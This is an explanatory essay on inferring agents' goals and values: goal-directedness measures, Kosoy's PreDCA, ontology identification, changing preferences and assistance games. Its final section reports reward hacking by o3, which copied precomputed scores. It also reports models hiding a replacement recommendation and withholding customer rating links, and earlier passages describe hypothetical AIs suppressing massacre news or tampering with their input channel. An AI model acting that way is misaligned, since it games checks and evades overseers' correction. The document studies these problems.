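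Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent explanations gave the triangle one of the balloons as a goal and allowed for some wrong moves. Each score in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so lower is better, and a difference of d means odds of e^d to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring explanation.

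| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

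The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The roundabout route to the blue balloon gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient route is unlikely to be an accident.

The results depend on which explanations the observer allows. The path that changes direction gets an agent score of 30.3 if agents may switch goals, but 92.1 if they may not, in which case the device explanation scores better. The wall-follower might want to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't among those the observer considered. Neither explanation fits the random path well, yet the formula still gives a 92 percent probability of a device because it divides all the probability between the two.

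Allowing every possible program as a device creates another problem. A device can contain a planner and a goal, so the agent explanation can be shorter than the device explanation by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones. If this speed penalty applies to devices but not to agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalising long goals more heavily to compensate.

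### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their observer has a causal model, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and proposes that one variable in it is a decision and that some utility function depends on another. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* is the improvement in predicting the decision that comes from assuming it serves that utility function, compared with assuming it is random:

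MEG(π, U) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's actual policy, n is the number of available actions, and π_β is the noisily rational policy for U. If the system makes several decisions, the improvements add up.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that always runs away from it scores the same because β can be negative.

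MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. They also proved that if an agent's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without looking far ahead, but can't tell from the score whether the agent ultimately wants tomorrow's outcome or is using it to influence next week's.

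The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* use a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must get past a cliff to a goal region while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The table shows the scores of agents that follow the best policy, first for the reward function they were maximising and then for the best-fitting utility function a neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best fit found |
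|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The best-fitting utility function keeps a high score because it values only the nearest goal squares, which the agent always heads for. An observer who took this function to be the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care about the other squares. This mistake would matter if something blocked the nearest ones.

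Mistakes reduce the score quickly. An agent that acted randomly a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward, although the network found a utility function that scored 26.1. This is probably because a noisily rational agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas a random step beside a cliff does lose a lot.

The observer's choice of variables matters even more. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, just as the walker's behaviour fitted "wants to do exactly this". This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable an agent cares about, the agent may look aimless.

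Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more specific one. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour are the same. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole then depends on how the modeller describes its choices. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

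These objections matter less if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, and a model can predict well even if another model would do equally well. The objections are more serious for a machine that has to help the mouse, because if someone swaps the cheese, what the machine should do depends on whether the mouse wanted that particular cheese or any cheese.

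### Tests on language models

Researchers have since studied goal-directedness in language models, using other measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by fully using its abilities, as estimated from simpler tasks. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

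Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, and all eight are now far behind the best. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. A model with a low score may still have goals, since it might be pursuing a different one from its training, such as finishing quickly.

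In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about 70 percent of the squares. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many of its errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a different goal.

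This evidence is only suggestive. On open ground, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The reconstructed maps also fit the model's moves worse overall than the real maps did, and altering the activity in any single layer didn't change the model's behavior.

In another experiment, the model showed signs of a goal that nobody had given it. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys lead to progress.

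### Which programs does the universe run?

The mouse, the triangle and the language model all had a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel removed this boundary in *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They object that an agent separate from the world, such as AIXI, can't predict what it will see from the laws of physics alone. It also needs *bridge rules* that map the world's particles to the pixels in its camera, and these rules may be longer than the laws themselves. Such an agent also gives its own viewpoint too much weight. "All my pixels are black" is a simple event for the agent, so it takes seriously the idea that physics changes when a towel covers its camera.

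A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, with the agent as one part of it. It covers the physical state of the world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. The agent can then ask which programs the universe runs. The universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of a robot that moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1, so a world with this robot runs the program.

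The test also works when the connection is uncertain. Suppose the robot moves left with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. The two cases share a probability of 0.2 for moving left and 0.1 for moving right. This total overlap of 0.3 could arise without the program, so the probability that the world doesn't run it is at most 0.3. The test sets no upper limit on the probability that the world does run it, because a closer look at the physics could always reveal another place where the output makes a difference.

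An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't use this test to find out whether the universe is calculating 2 + 2. The test therefore relies on infra-Bayesian beliefs, which leave the outputs of programs open without giving them probabilities. With ordinary probabilities, the method fails because it counts almost every program as running. Using infra-Bayesian beliefs is a new approach to the old problem of supposing that a program returns something it doesn't. Soto notes that the theory of these counterfactuals still needs work.

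### Weighing a goal's simplicity against the agent's success

Once an observer has found a program that the universe runs, Kosoy's formula gives the probability that it has the utility function U:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and π* is the program's actual policy. The denominator is the probability that a randomly drawn policy π would do at least as well by U if it replaced π*. A goal is therefore more probable if it is simple and if few random policies would serve it as well as π* does.

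| | Simple goal | Complicated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| Share of random policies that do as well | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ |
| Weight | 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻³⁰ = 2²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁻⁴⁵ = 2⁵ |

The odds are 2¹⁵ (32,768) to 1 in favour of the simple goal, although the program's success at the complicated one is less likely to happen by chance. The complicated goal would be more probable only if fewer than one random policy in 2⁶⁰ did as well as the program at achieving it.

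The formula also distinguishes a goal from its opposite, which a preference for simplicity alone can't do. Reversing the simple goal adds perhaps one bit, but nearly every random policy would do at least as well as the program by that reversed goal. The reversed goal's weight is therefore about 2⁻¹¹, and the odds against it are about 2³¹ to 1. The formula can tell the two apart because it assumes that agents are usually good at achieving their own goals.

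Kosoy's measure g expresses, in bits, how rare it is for a program to serve a goal as well as the given program does. For the simple goal, g is 30. Subtracting the length of the goal, 10 bits, gives a score of 20 for how much the program resembles an agent. A table has a very high g for the goal of being exactly that table, but describing that goal takes so many bits that the table scores low as an agent.

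Soto gives a more familiar example. Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. She may want red things, or she may want exactly these four items in this order. Suppose the basket holds 32 kinds of food in equal numbers, four of them red. A random chooser would pick four red items with probability (1/8)⁴ = 2⁻¹². If "pick red things" takes 5 bits to write, its weight is 2¹² × 2⁻⁵ = 2⁷. A random chooser would pick the exact sequence with probability 2⁻²⁰, but the sequence takes 20 bits to write, so its weight is 1. If Alice then takes four more red items, the weight of "pick red things" rises to 2¹⁹, while the weight of the exact sequence, now eight items long, remains 1.

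### The choice of random policies

The exact list fails in this example because its description grows by one bit for every bit of success it explains. Another overfitted goal avoids this growth by specifying Alice's whole decision procedure, as in "do whatever this program would do". Suppose the program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and Alice makes 2,000 choices between two options. If a random policy tosses a fair coin for each choice, it matches all of hers with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The overfitted goal then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which grows with every further choice she makes.

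The remedy is to draw the random policies by simplicity too, so that a policy with a 1,000-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ however many choices it covers. Alice's own policy can be drawn, and it would match her performance, so the denominator can't fall much below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the overfitted goal's weight stays near 1. For the same reason, a program can look strongly like an agent only if its goal is much shorter than the program.

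This makes the result depend on a second prior as well as on the language used to measure goals. Neither K(U) nor the simplicity of a policy is computable, so a real machine would have to estimate both. The estimates would have to be accurate, because an error of 15 bits could cancel the odds of 32,768 to 1.

Even with perfect estimates, the formula could rank a crude substitute above what a person values. Suppose a person's behaviour serves two versions of happiness about equally well. One is certain chemical states in the brain, and the other is something richer that the person would endorse after reflection. If the chemical version takes 50 bits to specify and the richer one takes 80, the formula favours the chemical version by 2³⁰ to 1. A machine that acted on this might try to produce the chemical states directly. Soto is more hopeful, and expects simple utility functions to leave out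 people's biases because biases add complexity. That may be true, but values can be complex too, and the formula penalises both kinds of complexity in the same way.

### How PreDCA looks for its user

Kosoy's proposal for a safe AI, *PreDCA*, uses these tools to work out whom the AI should help. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and Soto describes the steps:

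1. *Precursor detection.* The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is one. So is that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded Earth but didn't.
2. *Classification.* The AI narrows this group down to its user. It can require that the user's actions reach it quickly, as those of someone in the same room would, and it can use a rough model of human thinking to exclude the cat. It can also require g to be in the human range, which should exclude superintelligent aliens.
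3. *Assistance.* The AI infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and then maximises it. If there are several users, it combines their utility functions.

Many programs could have produced the user's observed behaviour, so the AI chooses the one with the highest agent score. It uses only past behaviour, which is meant to stop it from influencing the user while inferring their goals. The user doesn't send the AI any rewards or instructions, so it has no such signal to tamper with.

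Classification also has to deal with imaginary precursors. An AI that favours simple hypotheses may consider the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation, because a simulated world can be simpler than the real one. The simulation's creator would then be a precursor, and the AI might serve that creator's goals. Kosoy and others call this an *acausal attack*, since the creator doesn't have to exist for the hypothesis to influence the AI. The limits on g and the model of human thinking are partly defences against it.

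PreDCA is still an outline, and Soto lists what must be true for it to succeed. The theory of agency must give common-sense answers in the messy real world, and developers must be able to build a capable AI with this particular structure. It must also be acceptable to maximise the goals that a group of people have now, which requires those goals to leave room for moral development.

### Worlds that are worse than nothing

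The formula can find only goals that the physicalist theory can express, and the theory seems to exclude some common ones. Under its *monotonicity principle*, the universe running more programs can't make an outcome worse. The principle follows from the one-sided test for running programs. An agent can never rule out that some program is running, and an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If the agent dislikes a program, it has to assume that the program will run no matter what the agent does, so the dislike can't affect its choices.

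Suppose an agent cares only about being in a green room, which it enjoys, and being in a red room, which is painful. It would naturally prefer having neither experience to having only the painful one, but the principle requires the painful experience to be at least as good as none. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad, however much that copy suffers. For an agent with wider concerns, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about.

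People can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and they sometimes act to prevent them. PreDCA would have to explain those actions by some other goal. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. People may not reason as physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension to describe them. An agent may seem to prefer death to suffering because it assigns some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps one should accept the principle. The theory may also be wrong.

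A simple way to avoid the principle is to assume that no more programs run than the physics requires. But the conclusions may then conflict with those from a more detailed description of the same physics, which Kosoy and Appel expect would interfere with learning. A 2025 reformulation tries to remove the principle. If it succeeds, an AI using PreDCA could represent a user who wants to prevent suffering as having that goal.

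### Goals that affect intelligence

Kosoy's approach assumes that an agent divides into a goal and a level of skill at pursuing it. Jessica Taylor, a co-inventor of the reflective oracle, questioned this assumption in 2025 and proposed starting from intelligence instead. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve things useful for almost any goal, such as gaining energy. One would then compare the behaviour of many agents with the same design and equal intelligence, and check whether a utility function describes the differences.

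Taylor's simplest example is an agent that can go left or right and stay there. It assigns a value to each of three states, and the value of the starting point must equal the higher of the other two. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the starting point is worth 5. Changing the 3 or the 5 and recalculating the starting value gives the agent a different goal. Changing only the starting value makes the three values inconsistent, and in larger problems an arbitrary change of this kind could make the agent behave wastefully. The values of left and right therefore act as a utility function, although the agent has no separate list of final goals. The same may be true of a mouse, whose brain might store how promising various situations are without storing what ultimately makes them good. If states lead back to one another in loops, it is harder to say which values are free to change.

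Goals may also affect intelligence. A very impatient agent neglects to gather resources, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible has little use for them. Some goals might make an agent unusually intelligent by this definition. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in patterns that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers. This goal would give them abilities that other agents with the same beliefs would lack.

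Taylor doesn't rule out a design in which goals and intelligence vary independently, but thinks it would be hard to find. This matters for PreDCA because g depends on both the agent's skill and its goal. If a quarter of random policies achieve a goal as well as a brilliant planner, g is only 2 bits. The same planner might reach 30 bits with a harder goal. A person with easily satisfied wants could therefore have a g below the human range, and the AI might overlook its user.

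## Acting on inferred goals when the observer shares the world

An observer that has identified the right person and inferred the right goal still has to act on it. The goal describes things as the person sees them, so the observer must work out what those things correspond to in its own world model. The two also share a world, so each can affect the other. The observer's actions may change what the person wants, and the person may behave differently if they know the observer is drawing conclusions from their behaviour.

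### Looking for diamonds

A standard example of the translation problem is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose its designers know about atoms but not what they are made of. The machine's world model is a list of atoms, with the number 6 standing for carbon. In diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others, so the utility function counts the 6s bonded to four other 6s. The machine then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no 6s, so the utility function assigns zero to every future in that model.

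The machine may still give a small probability to worlds in which atoms are basic. In such a world, a giant computer made of atoms might be simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. Suppose the machine is 99.9 percent sure of the new physics. A plan that would make a million tonnes of diamond under the new physics counts as zero tonnes. A plan that would make one tonne if the giant computer exists counts as 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 tonnes, so the machine prefers it and, in effect, ignores what happens in the world it almost certainly lives in.

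A person would decide that a carbon atom had "really" been a nucleus with six protons all along. This step is hard to state as a general rule, and researchers call the problem *ontology identification* (an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing). The step can also raise new questions about value. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and nothing in the original goal determines whether diamond made of it counts. Similarly, knowing exactly which mental abilities a chimpanzee shares with humans doesn't settle how much to care about it. The machine could ask its designers, but first it would have to find them in its new model, and it would have the same problem again if it had defined them as objects made of 6s.

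### Values inside a person's model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values resemble the diamond goal. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. People care about the actual state of these things, not just their estimate of it. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, and a comforting lie wouldn't satisfy that wish.

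This causes trouble when the person's model is wrong. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. An observer's more accurate world model contains no ghosts, so the goal is undefined in that model. If the observer adopts the person's model instead, it will make bad predictions. This difficulty can arise whenever the two world models differ. Wentworth assumes a person who reasons perfectly and is a separate agent, so human error and embeddedness aren't the cause.

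An observer that confuses the world with a person's picture of it can do great harm. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but can't object to a massacre that the pictures leave out. Suppose the AI concludes that worlds with such reports are worth −100 and all others 0. If preventing a massacre would subtract 10 from that value and keeping it out of the news would subtract 1, the AI will keep it out of the news.

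If the AI instead described its possible actions and asked the person to rank them, the person would have to foresee all the effects and might not have the concepts to describe them. A premodern thinker, for example, couldn't have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Watching the person's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because no choice reveals that people care about strangers whose lives they will never affect.

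An observer can fill some of these gaps by working out why people value things, as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, by the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and believes that a vaccination lowers her risk from 10 to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.04 × (−100) − 0.10 × (−100) = 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. An observer who sees her get the injection can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and can predict what she would think of other ways to avoid it. Similarly, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without having seen the cousin near one.

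Values inferred this way can rest on false beliefs. Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking and expects it to do 1 unit of harm, when it actually does 20. Smoking is worth 4 by the smoker's beliefs and −15 by the facts, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which figure a machine should act on. The observer can at least calculate both, because its own model also contains health, but if a person values the happiness of ghosts, there is no factual figure to calculate.

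### People who drink, age and disagree with themselves

Even a perfect translation describes a person at one moment, from one source of evidence. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Wentworth argues that many difficulties in defining human values arise because people are physical parts of the world.

One difficulty is that people have no clean output channel. Suppose an AI learns what its operator wants from what the operator types, and a cat sometimes walks across the keyboard. If the AI treats all the typing as the operator's, it will learn some of its goals from the cat. A filter for cats may also remove messages that are strange but important. Wentworth says that nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's output, so being uncertain about where that output is doesn't help the AI. A commenter objects that such a channel could exist, but that nobody could guarantee it against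 tampering. Even then, the AI couldn't take the typing at face value, and it might itself be what tampers with the channel. An AI that uses an image recogniser to identify its user has a similar weakness, since drugs could change the user without changing what the camera sees.

People's values also change. It seems sensible to ignore what the party guest wants after the third drink, although people often drink to become less inhibited, so the guest may have chosen while sober to let their drunk self decide. Hunger changes what people want within hours, and age does so over decades. Someone who makes a binding commitment when young may later no longer want to do what it requires, and a helpful machine would have to decide whether to enforce it. Wentworth once switched sides on a political question within half an hour because of an argument he hadn't considered before.

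Different parts of a person can want different things at the same time. Someone may play a pointless clicking game for hours while wishing they were working. Social pressure complicates this, because people sincerely adopt the values of those around them. Wentworth describes someone who gets drunk to have an excuse for doing what they wanted to do anyway, sincerely regrets it the next day, and does it again the following weekend. A model of temptation like the one Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used could treat the weekend's behavior as a lapse, while a model of conformity could treat the regret as the distortion. Choosing between these models requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

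Some values also depend on things that never happen. People may enjoy a meal less if they had to give up another that was nearly as good, and they often dislike being forced into an option they would have picked anyway. A machine that gave people their favourite option without asking could therefore leave them less happy than if they had chosen it themselves.

### When the observer changes the goal

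If a person's values can change, an observer that acts on them can also change them. Suppose a service recommends one video a day for ten days. A viewer at first rates documentaries 6 and outrage clips 2, but after three days of outrage clips starts to enjoy them and rates them 9.

| | Documentaries | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the viewer's ratings at the time | 10 × 6 = 60 | 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 |
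| Total by the viewer's original values | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

A service that looks ten days ahead and adds up the ratings will choose the clips, even though the viewer would have objected at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods can reward such influence because they assume preferences stay fixed. Looking less far ahead can help, since a service that considers only today's rating recommends a documentary every day and never starts to change the viewer's preferences. But it would also never suggest a first language lesson that is dull today and useful next year.

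The service could judge everything by the original values instead. PreDCA does something similar by inferring the user's goals from what the user did before the AI existed. This removes the incentive to change the viewer, but it treats every later change as worthless. The table would look the same if the second column described operas that the viewer came to love after three boring evenings, so the numbers can't show whether the viewer has been educated or manipulated. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too risk-averse.

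### Hiding a taste for cat videos

People can also influence the observer. Suppose a viewer likes an occasional cat video, and watching the one on the screen is worth 1 while skipping it is worth 0. The viewer believes that watching will fill the next ten recommendations with cat videos worth only 0.2 each, while skipping will bring a mix of videos worth 0.6 each. Watching is worth 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 and skipping is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the viewer expects to gain 3 by pretending not to be interested.

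An observer who thinks the viewer considers only the current video will misread the skipping. With β = 1, and even prior odds on whether watching is worth 1 or −1 to the viewer, one skipped video makes the observer 73 percent confident that the viewer dislikes cat videos, and five raise that to 99.3 percent. The mistake does the viewer no harm as long as the algorithm stays the same. But if the service introduces a better algorithm that could show one cat video a week, it won't show this viewer any.

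*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users would mostly pick whatever they like best, because few would make the effort to manipulate a system they don't fully understand. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving 750 people a music player. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly learned from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it mainly learned from listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they weren't merely following hints from the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they try to shape their recommendations in everyday life, for example by ignoring songs they like or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

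The experiment drew attention to the algorithm, so it may overstate how much people adapt when nobody mentions it. It still shows that ordinary users do treat their own behaviour as a message. Goal inference that leaves this out is misspecified even if it models people's errors correctly.

### Assistance games

An observer can allow for this by treating the interaction as a game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world and aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions. The human knows θ, which describes the human's goal, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot always aims to get the human what they want. If it learns that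 someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to bring them coffee and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items of her choice while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and suppose the robot assumes that she simply makes whatever she likes best.

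| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples, worth 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is exactly 0.5 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's response. She has misrepresented her taste, but the robot's estimate of θ is now closer to the truth. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed option is worth 51, so she should make two staples if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips if θ is above 51/92, and between those values she should make one of each. A robot that knows this will infer from one of each that θ is in that range, and each player's strategy will then be a best response to the other's.

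The model makes the strong assumptions that the woman knows her own goal, that the goal never changes, and that both players start from the same probabilities for it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a version in which even the amount of noise in the human's choices is common knowledge. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that these robots are uncertain which utility function a person has but always assume that the person has one. The model doesn't fit the viewer who came to love outrage clips, or someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album.

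The robot also needs to know whether the person is trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which the person is powerless if the robot assumes they aren't. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs the next block at the side. The robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 25 percent.

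Suppose the person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. If the robot thinks people consider only the task, it calculates that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done this half the time. Its probability for the low shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40 percent. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would also have completed the tall shape. No move by the person leads to the low shape, however rational the robot thinks people are.

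A robot that expects people to choose informative moves does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. But this robot misreads people who don't think about what their moves convey. The table shows how often each pair builds the right shape if a quarter of people want the low one.

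| | Person considers only the task | Person chooses informative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects task-only moves | 75% | 75% |
| Robot expects informative moves | 62.5% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this pattern is general. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching never gives a better result than wrongly assuming that they aren't, as long as people who try to teach the simpler robot do at least as well as people who don't. They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would use what they did. Even with those people, the robot that expected teaching did no better than the simpler one, perhaps because some taught more than others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects informative moves at least gives people a way to get either shape. Their argument is strongest for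 people who use the same robot often enough to learn how it responds.

Assistance games used to be limited to tiny examples because good strategies were hard to compute. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It reduced the number of blocks a simulated human had to place or break from about 200 to 158, and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 percent. It also helped real players and learned from their corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for games that repeat many times. In the long run, the pair's average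 reward is at least about 63 percent of what the best joint strategy would have achieved. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows one of the algorithms, which real people may not do.

These results make no progress on the translation problem, because a goal in the Minecraft game is a grid of blocks, and the human and the assistant describe blocks in the same way.

### Does common sense solve the problem?

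Rohin Shah argued to Wentworth in comments at the end of 2019 that language models may pick up people's concepts without a theory of translation, because they learn from so much human writing. Useful AI systems will need common sense, he said, and common sense already deals with most of the problems of embedded humans. It also helps with prediction, since someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" can guess the real number better if they recognise the exaggeration. Shah thought two problems would remain: getting the AI to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, and making sure it doesn't deceive people.

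Wentworth answered that the kind of common sense every capable system acquires isn't enough to identify human values. An AI may know that a cat is on the keyboard, but if its objective is about what comes out of the keyboard, that fact gives it no reason to act differently. Shah replied that developers could train an AI to follow instructions instead of giving it an explicit objective. Wentworth pointed out that the training data would still come from people at keyboards, so the policy that best predicted the data would predict what people type, not what they want. Shah expected AI systems to learn to predict what a person wants, because that is simpler than simulating the person and the room. He called this an empirical prediction. He did not expect it to hold for arbitrarily powerful systems, and Wentworth agreed.

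Shah's prediction about knowledge has held up well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans how appropriate various actions are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did, and three later models did better than 96 to 99 percent of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average while people gave their own opinions. A model that knows the average opinion may also still not know what a particular person wants. And the models tended to make the same mistakes, so checking one against another would miss some of them. For example, GPT-4.5 expected people to disapprove of waving to a friend in one's own room, though most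 had no objection.

An AI system may know what a person wants and still not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead wrote one that found the answer the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Cheating occurred in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, but at more than 43 times that rate on another set, where the model could often see exactly how the scoring worked.

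Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found similar behaviour outside programming. Two of their eight tests involve controlling what people see or say, much like the AI that takes over the keyboard. In one, a customer service model can withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers. In the other, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. Every model exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight tests. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. Explicitly forbidding the behaviour reduced it a lot but did not eliminate it.

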